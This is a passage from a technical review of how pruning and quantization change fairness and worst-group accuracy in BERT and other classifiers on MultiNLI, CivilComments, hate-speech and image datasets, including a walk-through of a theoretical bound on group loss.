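| 90% | 64.6 | 30% | about 8% |
| 99% | 33.6 | 66% | about 7% |

Disagreement depends on how the network trains after pruning. When the surviving weights kept their trained values instead of being reset to their initial ones, disagreement was 3% at 20% sparsity and 16% at 90%. At 99% sparsity, accuracy is about the same as that of a classifier that gives every example the same label, so little can be learned about particular kinds of text from the disagreements there.

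*As easy as PIE* reports that both dense and pruned models are less accurate on the disagreements than on the whole test set, and that pruning lowers accuracy much more on them. The selection method partly guarantees both results. When two majorities choose different labels, at most one can be right. Let D be the share of examples with disagreement, and let d and p be the accuracies of the dense and pruned majorities on those examples. Then

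d + p ≤ 1

The average of the two accuracies therefore cannot exceed 50%, however easy the examples are. With two labels, exactly one of the two majority predictions is right on each example, so the average is always 50%.

On all other examples, the two majorities give the same label and are right or wrong together. The whole difference between their overall accuracies must therefore come from the disagreements:

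dense accuracy − pruned accuracy = D × (d − p)

Suppose the dense and pruned majorities disagree on 110 of 1,000 examples. The dense majority is right on 78 of these, the pruned majority on 24, and neither on the remaining 8. Pruning then lowers overall accuracy by 54 examples, or 5.4 points. On the disagreements alone, accuracy falls 49 points, from 71% to 22%. The loss looks about nine times as large there because the same 54 examples are divided by 110 instead of 1,000.

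The last column of the table combines the two formulas, using the runs' average accuracy as an estimate of the majority's accuracy. At 50% sparsity, accuracy falls by 5.4 points and D is 0.11, so d − p is about 0.49. Because d + p cannot exceed 1, p can be at most about 0.25. This limit falls as sparsity rises, which helps explain why the dense models' accuracy on the disagreements increases with sparsity while the pruned models' accuracy decreases. The set of disagreements also changes with sparsity, so the figures at different sparsities describe different texts.

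The share of disagreements is more informative than the accuracy on them, because it counts changes that cancel out in the average. In one SNLI example, the hypothesis puts rafters in a yellow boat, but the premise does not give the boat's colour. The dense majority wrongly chose "entailment" and the pruned majority correctly chose "neutral". In another, the premise describes a woman painting a mural, the hypothesis is that a woman is painting, and the pruned majority wrongly chose "contradiction". Together, these two changes would leave average accuracy the same.

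A disagreement between the pruned and unpruned models also does not necessarily mean that a shortcut failed. *As easy as PIE* found that the texts they disagree on tend to be longer and harder to read, but the differences on SNLI are small. Averaged over the pruning methods, these texts were at most 2% longer and had at most 6% more difficult words than the full test set.

The study found a stronger association in the training data. It scored each training example by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label during training. Disagreements were concentrated among the highest-scoring examples, and in some settings made up at least 80% of them. The paper calls such examples influential, but the score also measures error, so the result partly means that pruning changes predictions on examples where BERT already had large errors.

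Models would disagree on some examples even without pruning. Pairs of the 100 dense models that McCoy and colleagues trained disagreed on an average of 6.9% of MultiNLI examples. Sellam and colleagues found 6.4% disagreement for models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. On the non-entailed half of HANS, disagreement rose to 11.7%, so even dense models disagree more where the overlap shortcut fails.

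These figures compare single models, while the SNLI figures compare majority labels from 30 models, which should be much more stable. The 5% disagreement at 20% sparsity is therefore probably not all random variation. Training a second set of 30 dense models and comparing its majority labels with those of the first set would measure how much of the disagreement is random.

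## Accuracy by sparsity in toxicity and hate speech classifiers

Gee and colleagues also pruned BERT-base on CivilComments, a toxicity detection dataset, using the same sparsity levels and number of seeds as for MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy was higher than the dense model's at every sparsity level, even 80%. The table gives their results in percent, along with those for removing attention heads instead of individual weights.

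| Percentage removed | Average, weights | Worst group, weights | Change in worst group | Average, heads | Worst group, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.96 | 52.22 | – | 92.96 | 52.22 |
| 20% | 92.66 | 57.12 | +4.90 | 92.80 | 56.64 |
| 40% | 92.74 | 58.26 | +6.04 | 92.84 | 54.62 |
| 60% | 92.84 | 55.36 | +3.14 | 92.86 | 53.08 |
| 80% | 92.32 | 53.40 | +1.18 | 92.76 | 52.94 |

Average accuracy falls slightly in every pruned row, so it doesn't reflect the gain in worst-group accuracy. At 40% sparsity, the pruned classifier makes about 290 more mistakes than the dense one on the 133,782 test comments, but its worst-group accuracy is 6.0 points higher. Even the smallest group has 6,063 comments, so the pruned classifier must label roughly 370 or more additional comments correctly in the group where the dense classifier did worst. It therefore makes at least 660 more mistakes than the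 dense classifier in the other groups.

On CivilComments, pruned models have higher worst-group accuracy than the dense model, but the gain peaks at 40% sparsity and has mostly disappeared by 80%. Gee and colleagues write that worst-group accuracy improves as sparsity increases, which is true only relative to the dense model.

Differences between seeds could account for the smaller gains. *WILDS* trained DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, on the same comments with five random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy, measured on the benchmark's own 16 groups. At 3.6 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 2.3 points. The gain at 40% sparsity would be 2.6 times that standard error, and the gain at 80% would be half of it. Ravuru and Srivastava measured a smaller spread for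 BERT, 1.3 points, which would make seed differences an unlikely explanation for every gain except the one at 80%.

All four gains are also measured against the same five dense runs, so they would be overstated if those runs scored unusually low by chance. Another experiment by Gee and colleagues suggests the runs did not. Four models that used a new vocabulary but kept all of BERT's Transformer layers had worst-group accuracies between 50.3% and 52.1%, close to the dense model's 52.2%.

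### An average of 93% when 89% of comments are non-toxic

A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would have an average accuracy of 88.6% (118,558 of the 133,782 test comments) and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Dense BERT's average accuracy is only 4.3 points higher, and every pruned model in the table is within 0.7 points of dense BERT's average.

Even much larger changes to the network barely affect average accuracy on CivilComments. BERT-Tiny, a distilled model with 4 million parameters, averages 92.04% there, less than a percentage point below BERT-base, while on MultiNLI the gap is 17.7 points.

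Two quantized BERT models can also have nearly the same average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Static quantization lowers the precision of BERT's weights after training, while quantization-aware training prepares the network for the lower precision. Gee and colleagues measured average accuracies of 92.40% with static quantization and 92.50% with quantization-aware training. Worst-group accuracy differed by about 25 points, at 35.16% and 60.24% respectively.

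### Why the worst group measures missed toxicity

Gee and colleagues do not name the worst group, but it must consist of toxic comments. If dense BERT were right on only 52.22% of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity, it would make about 22,000 mistakes on them, but it makes about 9,400 in the whole test set. The non-toxic comments that do not mention an identity form an even larger group, so they cannot be the worst group either. The same reasoning holds at every sparsity in the table.

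Accuracy on a group of toxic comments is the share that the classifier labels toxic, also called recall or sensitivity. A worst-group accuracy of 52% therefore means that BERT misses 48% of the toxic comments in that group, compared with 42% at 40% sparsity.

False alarms caused by identity words occur in the non-toxic groups, where accuracy is much higher than in the worst group, so they could increase considerably without affecting worst-group accuracy. At 40% sparsity, the published figures are consistent with the classifier wrongly flagging up to about 16% of non-toxic comments that mention an identity. The actual rate is probably much lower, but a rise in worst-group accuracy does not show that false alarms stayed rare. Part of the gain may have come from a greater tendency to predict "toxic", which a later section examines.

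The published figures don't show which of the two toxic groups has the lowest accuracy. The training data suggest it is "toxic, no identity", because a classifier that treats identity words as a sign of toxicity would miss more toxic comments without those words.

### What changes with the 16 *WILDS* groups

*WILDS* pairs each of the eight identities with each label, so toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Muslims form separate groups.

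The groups overlap, since a comment about Black Christians belongs to both a "Black" and a "Christian" group. They also leave out the 59% of test comments that mention none of the eight identities. If "toxic, no identity" is the worst of the four groups, the 16-group measure excludes the comments on which BERT does worst. This may be one reason Ravuru and Srivastava's dense BERT scored 58.97% on the 16 groups, above the 52.22% that Gee and colleagues measured on four, though the two models were also trained differently.

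*WILDS* splits each identity by label because otherwise two identities could have equal accuracy even if the classifier flags too many harmless comments about one and misses too many toxic comments about the other.

Separating the identities also shows differences that are not visible when they are combined in the four groups. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that *WILDS* reports for DistilBERT trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments.

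| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6 | 69.2 |
| Female | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Male | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Other religions | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Muslim | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| LGBTQ | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| White | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| Black | 72.2 | 79.6 |

The classifier wrongly flags 28% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. It also catches more of the toxic comments about Black people, as expected if the word itself raises the toxicity score. The four-group version combines all eight non-toxic rows into one group of 46,185 comments, which hides most of this variation.

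The lowest accuracy in the table is for toxic comments that mention Christians (69.2%), but accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Black people is only three points higher. A small change in the network could therefore shift the worst group from one where the classifier misses toxicity to one where it raises false alarms. Some identity groups may also be harder to classify than others. *WILDS* suggests that crowdworkers may disagree more about comments on some identities, which would make those labels less reliable. None of the pruning experiments discussed here reports accuracy on these 16 groups.

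### BERT at 85% and 90% sparsity

In *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023) tested BERT-base at 85% and 90% sparsity, higher than the levels Gee and colleagues tested. They used Prune Once For All, which removes weights during pretraining so that one sparse network can serve many tasks without further pruning. They fine-tuned the sparse models on toxicity data from Jigsaw, the Google unit that also released the comments in CivilComments.

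Their three measures come from Borkan and colleagues and use the classifier's toxicity score, before any threshold turns it into a label. AUC, the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms, equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The three measures apply this calculation to different comments:

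| Measure | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | A low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the identity | Mention the identity | Poor separation within the identity |
| BPSN AUC | Do not mention it | Mention the identity | Scores too high for harmless comments about the identity |
| BNSP AUC | Mention the identity | Do not mention it | Scores too low for toxic comments about the identity |

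BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". The background is every comment that does not mention the identity, and "positive" means toxic. BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". Ramesh and colleagues combine the results for all identities into one number per measure.

| Version of BERT-base | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.975 |
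| 85% sparsity | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| 90% sparsity | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.973 |
| Dynamic quantization | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| DistilBERT | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

Pruning lowers the scores by at most 0.003. Ramesh and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that compression can harm fairness, but these results give little support for that conclusion in the case of pruned BERT. The measures can detect damage, since DistilBERT loses about 0.04 on two of them, but a loss for a single identity could still be missed in the combined figures.

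### Why AUC can stay flat while accuracy moves

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives two toxic comments scores of 0.62 and 0.55, and two non-toxic comments 0.40 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, all four labels are correct. If pruning lowers every score by 0.10, the toxic comments score 0.52 and 0.45. They still rank above the non-toxic ones, so AUC remains 1, but the classifier now misses one of them, and its accuracy on toxic comments drops from 100% to 50%. If pruning raised every score instead, the classifier would catch more toxic comments and eventually flag non-toxic ones.

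AUC can also change very little when only one identity's scores shift. In a simulation by Borkan and colleagues, one subgroup's scores were somewhat higher than the background's for both toxic and non-toxic comments. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC stayed at 1.0, and BPSN AUC was 0.99. Borkan and colleagues also propose a more sensitive measure, the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label. It is zero when a subgroup comment and a background comment are equally likely to have the higher score, and 0.5 when the subgroup comment always does. In the simulation it was 0.42, so the subgroup comment scored higher in 92% of pairs. One threshold could still separate toxic from non-toxic comments, but many others would have flagged harmless comments about the subgroup far more often than other harmless comments.

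AUC and worst-group accuracy can rank dynamic quantization and DistilBERT differently. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, quantization hardly changed AUC, while DistilBERT had clearly lower scores. In Gee and colleagues' experiment, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.3 points with quantization and 1.8 points with DistilBERT. The studies trained their models separately, so the comparison is loose. But it means that a 0.003 loss in AUC at 90% sparsity could accompany a large rise or fall in the share of toxic comments that BERT catches.

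Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to classify sentiment and counted how often the predicted label differed between two sentences with the same intended meaning, one in African American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. Dense BERT predicted different labels for 327 pairs, the 85% sparse model for 487, and the 90% sparse model for 333. Part of the difference probably comes from variation in training, because if sparsity alone caused the increase, the 90% sparse model would be expected to change more labels than the 85% sparse model.

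The same problem appears in their hate speech experiments with a multilingual BERT. Here the groups depend on who wrote the post, not on whom it mentions. The measure, equality difference, adds up how far each group's error rates lie from the overall rates, so zero means equal treatment. These are the results for the author's gender:

| Language | Dense | 10% sparsity | 50% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
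|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.075 |
| Italian | 0.070 | 0.260 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| Polish | 0.266 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.230 |
| Portuguese | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| Spanish | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.150 |

At 10% sparsity, the gap almost quadruples in Italian and falls by nearly three quarters in Portuguese. Removing the smallest tenth of the weights should barely change a network, so these changes more likely reflect differences in training or small test groups. The dense model was also a weak baseline. Ramesh and colleagues trained for at most five passes, and the dense model's overall AUC in English was 0.743, compared with 0.813 for the 90% sparse model.

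### Feed-forward and LSTM networks at extreme sparsity

Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Is the Lottery Fair?*, found that pruning widened the differences between groups. They tested two networks without pretraining, not BERT. One was a small feed-forward classifier that adds up the word vectors and passes the sum through three layers. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read.

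They used iterative magnitude pruning over 20 sparsity levels, removing 35% of the remaining weights in each round and rewinding the survivors to their initial values. After i rounds, the sparsity is

sparsity = 1 − 0.65^i

This gives sparsities of 35%, 58%, 73% and 82% after the first four rounds, and 99.97% at the last level plotted. Fifteen of the 20 levels are above 88%. If pruning affected only the three layers of the feed-forward network, about 28 of their 99,000 weights would remain at the last level.

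Hansen and Søgaard used CivilComments and reviews from Trustpilot in Danish, German and English. For CivilComments, they formed seven groups based on the race and gender that a comment mentions, with 100 test comments in each. Unlike Gee and colleagues, they did not split the groups by label. They scored each group with F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags.

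At each sparsity, they trained five times and calculated

disparity = highest F1 of any group in any run − lowest F1 of a different group in a different run

They then fitted a straight line to the disparity over the pruning rounds. The slope, multiplied by 100, is the average increase in F1 points per round. With ordinary training, it was positive in 14 of 16 combinations of network, dataset and pruning method (one threshold per layer or one for the whole network). On CivilComments it was positive in all four:

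| Network | One threshold per layer | One threshold for the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.497 | 0.339 |
| LSTM | 0.823 | 0.252 |

The steepest slope, 0.823, corresponds to an increase of 16 points over the full range but only about 3 points by 82% sparsity. The early increase is probably even smaller, because Hansen and Søgaard found the effect mostly at high pruning rates.

Their measure also mixes differences between groups with differences between runs. Suppose two groups both score 80 in one run and both score 70 in another. The disparity is 10 points, even though the groups score equally in each run, because the formula compares the best group in one run with the worst group in the other. If heavy pruning makes training less stable, the disparity rises even when pruning harms all groups equally. Hansen and Søgaard acknowledge that instability explains part of their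 result. Calculating the gap within each run and then averaging would have avoided this problem.

Small test groups further inflate the measured disparity. If seven groups of 100 comments all had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest and lowest measured values would still differ by about 11 points on average. This sampling noise alone would not create an upward slope, but it makes the slope harder to estimate.

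If the 16 slopes were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 14 or more would be positive only 0.2% of the time. They are not independent, since they share four test sets, but chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Hansen and Søgaard also left out runs in which heavy pruning made the network give every text the same label. Such a network would not necessarily have a large disparity, so including these runs could have raised or lowered the slopes.

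### Removing whole layers from BERT

Irina Proskurina, working with Guillaume Metzler and Julien Velcin, found that pruned transformers became biased in hate speech detection. The team removed whole layers rather than using magnitude pruning. According to *DIKé project*, Velcin's slides on fairness in compressed language models, they removed 2, 4 or 6 layers from BERT and RoBERTa, and 1, 2 or 3 from their distilled versions. They chose the layers by estimating how much each one contributed, then fine-tuned the pruned models on hate speech.

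The data came from *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of posts in which annotators marked the target community and the words that justified their label. The study covers ten communities, including women, Arabs and Asians. Proskurina measured Subgroup AUC for each community and tested whether pruning affected them equally. In the version that Velcin presents in *Auditing and mitigating biases in (compressed) LMs*, the test compares two changes:

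change for community t = F1 on posts about t, dense − F1 on posts about t, pruned

overall change = F1 on all posts, dense − F1 on all posts, pruned

If pruning damaged all communities equally, the two would be about equal. The study counts the communities for which they differ significantly. This tests for unequal damage better than Hansen and Søgaard's disparity does, because it does not count a general loss of quality as bias.

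Proskurina and her co-authors found identity-based bias in models that kept 70% or less of their weights, even where overall performance had barely dropped. In slides, Velcin makes the stronger claim that removing any layer reduces fairness. Removing four of BERT's twelve layers leaves 67% of the layers and about 74% of all parameters. Zeroing the same number of weights, but choosing the smallest ones, would give 33% sparsity in the Transformer layers, a level at which Gee and colleagues found gains on CivilComments.

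The pruned models tended to classify neutral posts about a community as offensive or hateful. To counter this, Proskurina added a term to the training loss that rewards attention to the words annotators had marked. For BERT, Velcin reports a Subgroup AUC of 0.59 without this term and 0.80 with it. The 0.59 is not far above the 0.5 that random scores would give, and far below the 0.92 that Ramesh and colleagues measured on Jigsaw, so the datasets or classifiers evidently differ a great deal.

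### Why the findings seem to conflict

The table compares the experiments on toxicity and hate speech. The last row refers to Proskurina's study.

| Experiment | Network | What pruning removed | Groups | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gee and colleagues | BERT-base | 20% to 80% of weights | Label, and any identity | Worst-group accuracy | 1 to 6 points higher |
| Ramesh and colleagues | BERT-base | 85% or 90% of weights | Identity mentioned | Three AUC scores | At most 0.003 lower |
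| Hansen and Søgaard | Feed-forward, LSTM | Up to 99.97% of weights | Race and gender mentioned | F1 gap across groups and runs | Wider in 14 of 16 settings |
| Velcin | BERT, RoBERTa and distilled versions | Up to half of the layers | Target community | F1 and Subgroup AUC | Unequal losses |

Most of the conflict between Gee and colleagues' gains and Proskurina's losses could arise because their measures count different mistakes. Suppose pruning makes a classifier more likely to label doubtful comments toxic. The classifier will catch more toxic comments, which raises worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, but it will also flag more harmless posts about minorities, which is the bias that Proskurina describes. If the ranking of comments stayed the same, Ramesh and colleagues' AUC scores would not change. No one has tested all of this on a single pruned model, so it remains a conjecture, and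 the difference between removing layers and removing small weights may matter just as much.

Sparsity probably explains more of Hansen and Søgaard's result than architecture does. *As easy as PIE* found that BERT is more prone than a bidirectional LSTM to losses concentrated on a subset of examples, so if architecture were decisive, pruning should have done more harm in the BERT experiments. Gee and colleagues stopped at 80% sparsity, whereas only four of the pruned levels in Hansen and Søgaard's networks were below 83%.

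Recent research on pruning and bias has mostly moved to generative models. *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* compares versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral on pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic term, drawn from about 600 terms. It measures the difference in how well a model predicts the two prompts. The effect of compression varied greatly between models. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), from the same French research project as Proskurina's study, develops a pruning method for large language models that takes bias into account.

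*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech recognition, cites two direct comparisons in which pruning was riskier than quantization, one for protected groups and one for trustworthiness more broadly. Gee and colleagues found the reverse on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy was 53% to 58% after magnitude pruning and 35% to 37% after the two forms of quantization without further training. The third form, quantization-aware training, reached 60%. Training the network during or after compression may therefore matter more for worst-group accuracy than the choice between pruning and quantization.

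## Why heavy pruning can cost the weakest group most

At 80% sparsity, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 23.7 points lower than the dense model's on MultiNLI but 1.2 points higher on CivilComments. An explanation of why pruning harms some classes and groups more than others should fit both results. Most existing explanations come from image classification, where researchers first noticed the effect.

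### Uneven losses in image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They removed weights by magnitude during training and trained 30 networks at each sparsity level. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by a different amount from overall accuracy.

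| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68 | – |
| 30% | 76.46 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 637 |

The count includes classes that did better than average, but the typical loss was larger than the typical gain. The evidence at 30% sparsity is weak because Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance level, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if pruning affected them all equally.

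Some of the damage was also on images with no clear right answer. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones the dense and pruned networks labelled differently. Among the images labelled differently, 20% had a wrong or inadequate official label, compared with 9% of the other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examined how pruning affects different groups of people, using a network that classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. At 95% sparsity, the network's overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. The paper reports the relative increase in each error rate, and the table converts these increases to percentage points.

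| Group | Error rate, dense | Error rate, 95% sparsity | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.7% | 67.9% | 5.3 |
| Blond women | 19.1% | 26.8% | 7.7 |
| Men who are not blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| Women who are not blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves overall accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on examples with rare attributes. They emphasise the relative rise in false alarms, which was 50% for men and 6% for women. In percentage points, the rises were 0.5 and 0.3. Blond men had the lowest accuracy of any group and made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, compared with 14% for blond women, yet they lost fewer percentage points of accuracy than blond women did.

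### Highly sparse networks without more bias

Later work on the same photographs found that heavy pruning does not necessarily increase bias. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained networks to predict 40 attributes at once, such as smiling or wearing a necktie. Accuracy rose from 90.4% in the dense network to 91.3% at 95% sparsity.

Their main measure, bias amplification, compares the classifier's labels with the true ones. If men make up 70% of the people who have an attribute and 75% of those the classifier labels as having it, the amplification is 0.05. Amplification rose only slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity, and more clearly above 95%. The measure does not depend directly on accuracy, so a small group could have lost accuracy while amplification stayed flat.

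Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better results to longer training and to a single magnitude threshold for the whole network, whereas Hooker and colleagues pruned each layer separately. If this explanation is right, some of the harm in the earlier studies came from how the researchers pruned rather than how many weights they removed.

An extreme case comes from a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed 80% of the weights in every layer. The first layer has only 192 weights, so 38 remained, and almost half of its 64 filters lost all their inputs. The average F1 score over the 34 types fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas kept all 192 of those weights and pruned the other layers as before, the score fell by only 0.013.

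Gee and colleagues also pruned BERT layer by layer, but the same failure is unlikely in BERT. The smallest weight matrix in its Transformer layers has about 590,000 entries, and about 118,000 remain at 80% sparsity. Even the new classification layer, if they pruned it, would keep about 150 weights per label. The collapse that Biswas studied also involved running averages stored in the network's normalisation layers, and BERT's normalisation layers store none. A single threshold for all layers might still have preserved BERT's worst-group accuracy better, but in the similar-sized OPT-125M it made text prediction worse.

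### An upper limit on a group's loss

In *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain mathematically why the same pruning can harm groups differently. They derive an upper limit on how much a group's loss can increase when pruning sets some weights to zero.

Let θ be the trained weights and d the change that pruning makes to them. For a removed weight, the entry in d is minus its old value, and for a surviving weight it is zero. Let J_G be the average loss on the examples in group G. The increase in that group's loss is

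R_G = J_G(θ + d) − J_G(θ)

The limit follows in three steps.

1. Expand the loss around the trained weights, as in the earlier Taylor expansion but with the group's own examples:

   R_G ≈ d · ∇J_G + ½ dᵀ H_G d

Here ∇J_G is the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights, and H_G is the Hessian, the table of curvatures. The approximation omits terms that grow with the cube of the distance.

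2. Limit the slope term. The product of two lists of numbers cannot exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so d · ∇J_G ≤ ‖d‖ × ‖∇J_G‖. The two sides are equal only if pruning moves the weights in the direction in which the group's loss rises fastest.

3. Limit the curvature term. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ_G, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most sharply. No other direction has a higher curvature, so dᵀ H_G d ≤ λ_G × ‖d‖².

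Together these give

R_G ≤ ‖∇J_G‖ × ‖d‖ + ½ λ_G × ‖d‖² + terms of order ‖d‖³

The distance ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights that pruning removed. It is the same for every group because all groups share one network, so any difference between the groups' limits must come from their gradients and curvatures.

Suppose group A has a gradient norm (the length of its gradient) of 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 2, while group B has 0.6 and 8. At a distance of 0.5, and ignoring the cubic terms, A's loss can rise by at most 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 and B's by at most 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30. At a distance of 1, the limits are 1.1 and 4.6. Doubling the distance increases the difference between the limits from 1.0 to 3.5 because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance. This is the argument's explanation for why damage becomes more unequal as sparsity rises.

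### Small groups, poorly fitted groups and close decisions

Tran and colleagues link the gradient to group size. When training has reached a minimum, the average gradient over all the training examples is zero. With two groups whose shares of the data are s_A and s_B, this means

s_A × ∇J_A + s_B × ∇J_B = 0

The two groups' gradients must point in opposite directions, and the smaller group's must be longer to balance the larger group's. If the groups' shares are 90% and 10%, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as long.

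The proof works only for two groups. Suppose three groups have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their gradients for a single weight are 3, −5 and 0. The weighted average is zero, but the smallest group has no gradient. MultiNLI has six groups and CivilComments four, so size alone does not determine which groups have the larger gradients. Tran and colleagues did find the expected pattern in photographs of faces. When they repeated one group's training examples up to 20 times, its gradient norm eventually fell below those of the other groups.

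Poorly fitted groups also tend to have larger gradients. The gradient for a single example is the prediction error multiplied by the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.95, the error is 0.60 instead of 0.05, or twelve times as large. A group with many high-error examples can have a large gradient, although the gradients of individual examples may partly cancel.

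Closeness to the decision boundary enters through the curvature. For a classifier with two labels that gives one of them probability p, Tran and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue is at most the group's average of

p(1 − p) × (sensitivity of the output)² + error × (curvature of the output)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an example with p = 0.5 can add about 25 times as much through this term as an equally sensitive example with p = 0.99.

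A small change in score is also more likely to change the predicted label when an example is near the decision boundary. Suppose pruning lowers the score for the correct label by 0.28 on two examples, where the score is the number the classifier turns into a probability. The probability falls from 0.95 to about 0.93 on the first example and from 0.55 to 0.48 on the second, so only the second is now misclassified.

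BERT's worst MultiNLI group, neutral examples whose hypothesis contains a negation word, plausibly fits this description. Dense BERT misclassifies about a third of them. On many of the rest, the negation word probably shifts the prediction towards "contradiction" and leaves only a narrow margin.

### Where the argument falls short for BERT

The limit is only an upper bound on the damage, so a group with a high limit may lose little accuracy or none. On CivilComments, for example, the dense model was 52% accurate on the worst group, so its prediction errors there were large and the group's limit was probably high. But the group's accuracy rose at every sparsity that Gee and colleagues tested.

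At a minimum of the average loss, the groups' gradients cancel when weighted by group share, so their slope terms do too. If pruning raises one group's loss through this term, it lowers another's. If two groups make up 99% and 1% of the data, the effect on the small group is 99 times as large as the effect on the large group and has the opposite sign. A larger gradient therefore makes a group more sensitive to pruning, but the slope term can lower its loss as well as raise it. The curvature term is more likely to do harm, and it dominates as pruning moves the weights further.

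The limit may also be far above the real damage. It assumes that pruning moves the weights in the worst possible direction for the group, whereas magnitude pruning sets the direction without using any text. The approximation behind the limit also requires the change in the weights to be small. But if the weights follow a normal distribution, pruning moves them by 36% of the length of the whole weight vector at 60% sparsity and by 59% at 80%. The omitted cubic terms could then be large.

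The theorem also does not cover retraining. It compares the dense network with the network immediately after pruning, but engineers normally train the remaining weights before using the network. This training could restore the worst group's accuracy, but it may not if doing so raises the loss on larger groups, because a small group contributes little to the average loss. If Gee and colleagues pruned BERT before fine-tuning it, the theorem would not apply to their experiment, because the network would not yet have learned the task.

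The claim about small groups depends on when training stops. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT until it fitted almost every MultiNLI example, the training loss nearly vanished in all groups, so the groups' training gradients could differ only slightly. When they stopped training early, BERT got 91.5% of all training examples right but only 78.6% of those in the worst group, which would leave that group with larger errors. Gee and colleagues also stopped training early. But a network stopped early may not have reached a minimum, and the proof about group size requires one.

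Even fully trained BERT got a third of the worst group's test examples wrong, so gradients measured on test examples could still differ greatly between groups. The upper limit also applies to test examples, but the result about group size does not.

Tran and colleagues tested their argument on images, mainly of faces. Their network sorted the faces into five ethnic categories, which were both the labels and the groups. As they pruned more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for white faces, which made up 42% of the data, and fell sharply for the "other" category, which made up 7%. MultiNLI's groups instead combine a label with an attribute that can mislead the classifier. No one seems to have measured group gradients and curvatures in BERT and compared them with the losses after pruning. A later section covers a training method that Tran and colleagues developed from their argument to even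 out the groups' losses.

Evidence from speech recognition only partly supports the idea that the weakest group suffers most. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* tested the speech recogniser Whisper after removing whole layers. With two layers removed, the overall word error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers, already the highest of seven ethnic groups at 27.2%, rose by 0.9 points. Further pruning widened the gaps by ethnicity and gender but narrowed the gap between age groups, because the better-served age group got worse faster.

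A different mechanism could explain why the damage is sudden. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a few neurons matter much more for minority groups than for majority groups. Removing the neurons ranked highest by gradient or magnitude changed accuracy considerably on the minority groups and barely affected it on the others. Magnitude pruning removes small weights first, so it might leave such neurons mostly intact until sparsity is high. This explanation would fit BERT's results on MultiNLI, but it remains a guess until someone looks for these neurons in pruned BERT.

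### The intensification ratio

Whatever the cause, comparing unequal damage across tasks requires a common measure. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, start from a class's recall, which is the accuracy on that class. They express the difference between recall and overall accuracy as a fraction of accuracy:

normalised balance = (recall − accuracy) / accuracy

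A negative balance means that the classifier does worse on this class than overall. The intensification ratio compares the balance before and after pruning:

intensification ratio = balance after pruning / balance before pruning

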